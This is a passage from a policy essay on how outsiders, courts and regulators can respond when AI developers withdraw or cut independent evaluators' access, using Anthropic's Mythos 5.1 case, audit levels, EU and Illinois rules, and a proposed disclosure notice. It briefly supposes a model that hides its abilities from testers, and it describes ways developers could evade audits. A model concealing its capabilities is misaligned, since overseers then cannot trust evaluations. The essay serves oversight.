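Nobody has established that the White House request came before 1 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that Politico reported it more than three weeks after the release, just after both companies had launched other models on 22 September. The official described it as a longstanding policy, which suggests an earlier date. But the institute had received Anthropic's previous Mythos models, so the policy either allowed British testing after an American review or was newer than the official implied.

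Butcher writes that the White House order "prompted" Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but gives no evidence that the order came first. Reuters described a request, which Anthropic might have been free to refuse. Even if officials asked first, Anthropic might have welcomed the chance to avoid another awkward report, or it might have argued for the institute and lost.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic offered the institute anything else. Fable 5.1 was not a substitute because of its safeguards, but Anthropic might have offered access to Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's own computers in the United States, or access at a later date. If Anthropic refused such an arrangement when it was free to accept, evasion would again become more likely. Knowing the date and exact wording of the White House request would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

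## What should outsiders do when a developer withdraws?

The public learned of the White House request about two weeks after news broke that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. A hospital about to buy software built on Anthropic's models, or an insurer about to price a policy, might not have been able to wait that long. Outsiders in that position need responses that make sense before they know why the developer withdrew.

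### From a question to a fine

| Response | Who can use it | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a reason | Anyone, though large customers and officials are likelier to get an answer | After any withdrawal |
| Record the date, the old terms and the new ones | Evaluators, researchers, journalists | After any withdrawal |
| Lower confidence in the company's claims | Anyone who relies on them | When nobody else now checks those claims |
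| Make contracts or insurance depend on access | Customers, governments as buyers, insurers, investors | When the buyer needs the evidence whatever the motive |
| Investigate | Regulators, attorneys general, legislatures | When several signs have no shared innocent cause, or the developer refuses safer access |
| Penalise | Regulators and courts | When the company broke a legal duty or misled someone |

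A response is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the developer is hiding something, B is the benefit of the response if it is, and C is the harm if it isn't. Suppose the hospital could delay its purchase by three months. The delay does 1 unit of harm if the developer is innocent and brings 5 units of benefit if the developer is hiding a serious fault. At the earlier starting probability of 10 percent, the expected benefit is 0.5 and the expected harm is 0.9, so the hospital should buy now. If the developer then cuts its testers' access and the probability rises to 31 percent, the expected benefit is about 1.5 and the expected harm about 0.7, so the hospital should wait, even though the developer is probably innocent.

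A fine needs much stronger evidence. If fining an innocent company does as much harm as fining a guilty one does good, the probability of guilt, p, would have to exceed 50 percent to justify a fine, and most people would want it to be higher still before punishing anyone.

Outsiders should ask the developer narrow questions with checkable answers, such as "Did the evaluator finish its tests of this model?" A broad question like "Why have you become less open?" is likely to get a vague, promotional answer. Outsiders should also lower their confidence only in the claims that the departed evaluator used to check. If a developer drops its biology tester but keeps its hacking tester, its claims about hacking are as well supported as before.

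A customer can set the consequences of withdrawal in advance. Its contract might require the supplier to have each major model tested by an outside evaluator, report any cut in that evaluator's access, and let the customer leave without penalty if the tests stop. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, and require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. They think insurance suits accidents in everyday use better than the dangers of developing frontier models, which are much harder to estimate. Purchasing conditions and insurance requirements have little influence on a company that has nothing to sell.

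### How courts and trade officials treat refusal

In 1722 an English court heard the case of a chimney sweep's boy who had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty socket. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them, and to set the damages accordingly.

Lawyers call this an adverse inference, and modern courts use it more cautiously. American federal judges can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if they find that a party meant to deprive the other side of them. *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998) concerned a doctor who didn't come to court to give evidence about a birth. England's Court of Appeal set two limits in that case that would suit AI well. The other side must already have some evidence,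 however weak, for the silence to strengthen. A credible explanation for the silence weakens or removes the inference.

If a researcher published signs that a model hides its abilities, and the developer then cancelled the tests that would have checked, outsiders could reasonably count the cancellation against the developer. Without the researcher's evidence, they should infer much less. The goldsmith also had a duty to return the stones, whereas a developer that ends voluntary testing usually doesn't owe anyone the result. And unlike a court, the public can leave the question open.

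Trade authorities use a different rule. A company that sells goods abroad for less than it charges at home is dumping, and the importing country may add a duty to cover the gap. Officials need the exporter's sales records to calculate the gap. If the exporter won't provide them, World Trade Organization rules let officials use the "facts available" instead. If the exporter hasn't cooperated to the best of its ability, American law also lets the Commerce Department choose unfavourable facts, such as the gap alleged by the exporter's American competitors, though it must corroborate such figures where practicable.

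This rule suits an AI regulator better than the courts' rule because it lets the regulator adopt a working assumption without finding the developer guilty. If a developer withheld a model's hacking results, the regulator could assume the model was at least as capable at hacking as the best rival it had tested, and require the same safeguards. A developer with a weaker model could avoid the extra safeguards by disclosing its results.

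But the assumption has to be severe enough that no one gains by refusing. An exporter with a true gap of 60 percent gains if officials respond by assuming 40 percent, and a developer whose model was far ahead of all its rivals' models would gain if the regulator assumed it was only equal to them. The regulator could add a margin based on the trend in capabilities, but that margin would be a guess. The regulator would also need legal power to impose the safeguards, and it should treat a developer that can't run a test differently from one that won't share the result.

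Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 as a precedent. But under ISA 705, the auditor issues a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, not a finding that the accounts are false. AI evaluators would do better to follow the standard as written.

### What the public would learn under current rules and proposals

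The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief check from a thorough one.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | Can detect | Could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
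| 2 | Months; some internal workings, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs |
| 3 | Years; every model, and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

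They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A level 1 auditor isn't equipped to find concealment, so a developer's continued use of one is only mildly reassuring on that point.

Under this scheme, an auditor's report would state its level and list anything the company had refused to show. A developer that replaced a level 2 auditor with a level 1 auditor couldn't hide the drop by calling both "independent". The paper also suggests a public tracker naming each company's lead auditor, and certificates that lapse after a set time or when their assumptions no longer hold. If a developer dropped its auditor without replacing it, its certificate would eventually expire, even if nobody accused the developer of anything. Developers can ignore these proposals, however.

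The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin said that blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own" (The Next Web). A request for information must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for a misleading answer, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page.

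The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) addresses nominal access. It lets the Commission request every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and it bars the developer from imposing constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the Commission's evaluators did.

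The Commission could use these powers to ask a developer why it dropped an evaluator, and then appoint its own experts to run the missing tests. But the powers don't oblige the developer to announce that it has dropped the evaluator, and the public might learn little about the Commission's inquiry because the regulation protects business secrets.

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. The law covers only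 companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

An engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the bill's final passage, has the lead auditor sign the report and describe the information reviewed. Readers could therefore discover a new auditor by comparing two years' reports. The audit provisions in that text don't require the company to announce or explain the change.

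A company could also keep its auditor and drop the evaluators that test its models. Under the Illinois law, it must summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when it releases a model. Readers might notice that involvement had shrunk, but they wouldn't necessarily learn which evaluators had left or why.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) has the nearest deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Each company promised to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Free Press Journal, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the 31st and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the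 end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit never gets far. It could also replace a specialist evaluator with an accounting firm that checks paperwork, and still have an "auditor or evaluator". Its directors should hear of such a change, since the Accord has both the internal safety team and the outside auditor report to the board committee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar direct reporting line to the board as the basis of an internal auditor's independence. But the commitments due in December and January don't include telling the public when an auditor leaves.

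### A public notice when an evaluator leaves

A rule modelled on Form 8-K, which listed companies file when they change auditors, would fill this gap. A developer would publish a short notice within ten business days of ending an evaluator's access, cutting it materially, or leaving the evaluator out of a major release that it would normally have tested. The notice would state:

- the evaluator's name, and the dates on which its access began and changed
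- which side made the change
- what the evaluator had before and what it has now, including working days, model versions and the right to publish
- whether any tests were unfinished, or any findings unpublished
- the reason, or the name of a regulator that has received it in confidence
- the replacement, if there is one, and its terms.

The evaluator would attach its own letter saying it agrees with the notice, disagrees with it, or isn't free to comment. The third option is useful because readers would then know not to take the evaluator's silence as agreement.

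The accounting evidence suggests that dates and specific questions are more useful than general explanations, so a regulator that receives the notices should have the power to ask follow-up questions.

Such notices would also show how often evaluators leave. After a few years, researchers could compare how often evaluators left developers that were later found to have hidden something with how often they left other developers, and start replacing the guessed likelihood ratio of 4 with a measured one.

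Anthropic's exclusion of the British institute shows how a notice could help. If the White House request came before the release, a notice that a government had asked for the restriction would have spared Anthropic two weeks of suspicion. If the request came afterwards, Anthropic would have had to give a different reason or make a false statement.

One objection to the proposal is that a government might forbid the developer to mention the government's request, so the notice could report only the loss of access. Developers might also avoid short trials if each one ended in a public notice. Exempting trials whose end date was announced in advance would solve most of that problem. The exemption would not cover terms like those of METR's pilot, which let companies leave without a public announcement, and some companies might refuse to join a first trial without such terms. The public would learn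 more about departures, but some access might never begin.

An incompetent evaluator could use its letter as a threat, hinting that it will complain if the developer doesn't renew its contract. Limiting the letter to the facts in the notice would weaken the threat but not remove it. The remaining risk seems tolerable, since a developer with a good reason for not renewing could state it in the same document.

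Developers and evaluators could adopt the notice by contract before any legislature acts. The companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree, but outsiders could see that they had refused a standard clause.

### Problems with reacting to withdrawal

If outsiders react strongly when an evaluator leaves, a developer may keep the evaluator but give it only nominal access. It would help if notices covered material cuts to access, and if evaluators used a standard statement to report what access they had and whether they could reach a conclusion. Someone would still have to decide which cuts are material. A simple default might be to count a cut as material if the evaluator's working days fall by a quarter or more, or if it loses any type of access it had with the previous model.

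Penalties for withdrawal can also fall on the companies that opened up most. Suppose allowing outside tests is worth 10 units to a developer, and it sees a one in five chance of someday having to end them for an innocent reason. If outsiders would penalize it by more than 50 units for ending the tests, the expected penalty exceeds the benefit, and the developer is better off never allowing them. A rival that had always refused outside tests would face no such penalty.

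The best remedy is to require every developer to allow a minimum level of outside scrutiny, however much it allowed before. Customers can likewise ask all suppliers for current evidence instead of punishing the one that now provides less. Above the minimum, regulators should penalize only broken legal duties, false statements and refusals of lawful demands. A developer could also promise access for a fixed period, such as its next two major models, and let the promise expire openly. This would let it experiment without committing permanently.

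Evaluators may also stay quiet because they depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models. A compulsory letter would help because evaluators would no longer be choosing to complain. Funding from an industry levy, insurers or regulators would reduce their financial dependence, but they would still need developers to give them models to test. Only a legal right of access, like the Commission's, removes that dependence, and so far it belongs to a regulator and the experts it appoints. Until independent evaluators have a similar right, outsiders should ask them directly whether their access has changed and, if they say they can't comment, ask the developer.

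### Where to start

| Sign | First question to ask | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator is missing from a new system card | Did the developer leave it out, or did it decline the work? | Matching accounts from both sides |
| Testing time falls sharply | Could the evaluator still reach a conclusion? | The evaluator's own statement, with the dates it received each version |
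| The developer says an evaluator is insecure | Would it let the evaluator work on the developer's premises? | An accepted offer, or incident records that a third party has seen |
| The developer cites a government request | Who asked, when, and which evaluators did the request cover? | Dated confirmation from the officials |
| A model stays in-house for months | When did staff start using it, and for what? | Access records that a regulator or evaluator has examined |
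| A system card is late | Had the safety tests finished before release? | Dated test results |
| A promise disappears from a safety framework | Does the developer still do what it promised? | The evaluator's terms for the next major model |
| Departing safety staff say nothing | Are they free to criticise the company? | The exit agreements, or a public release from them |
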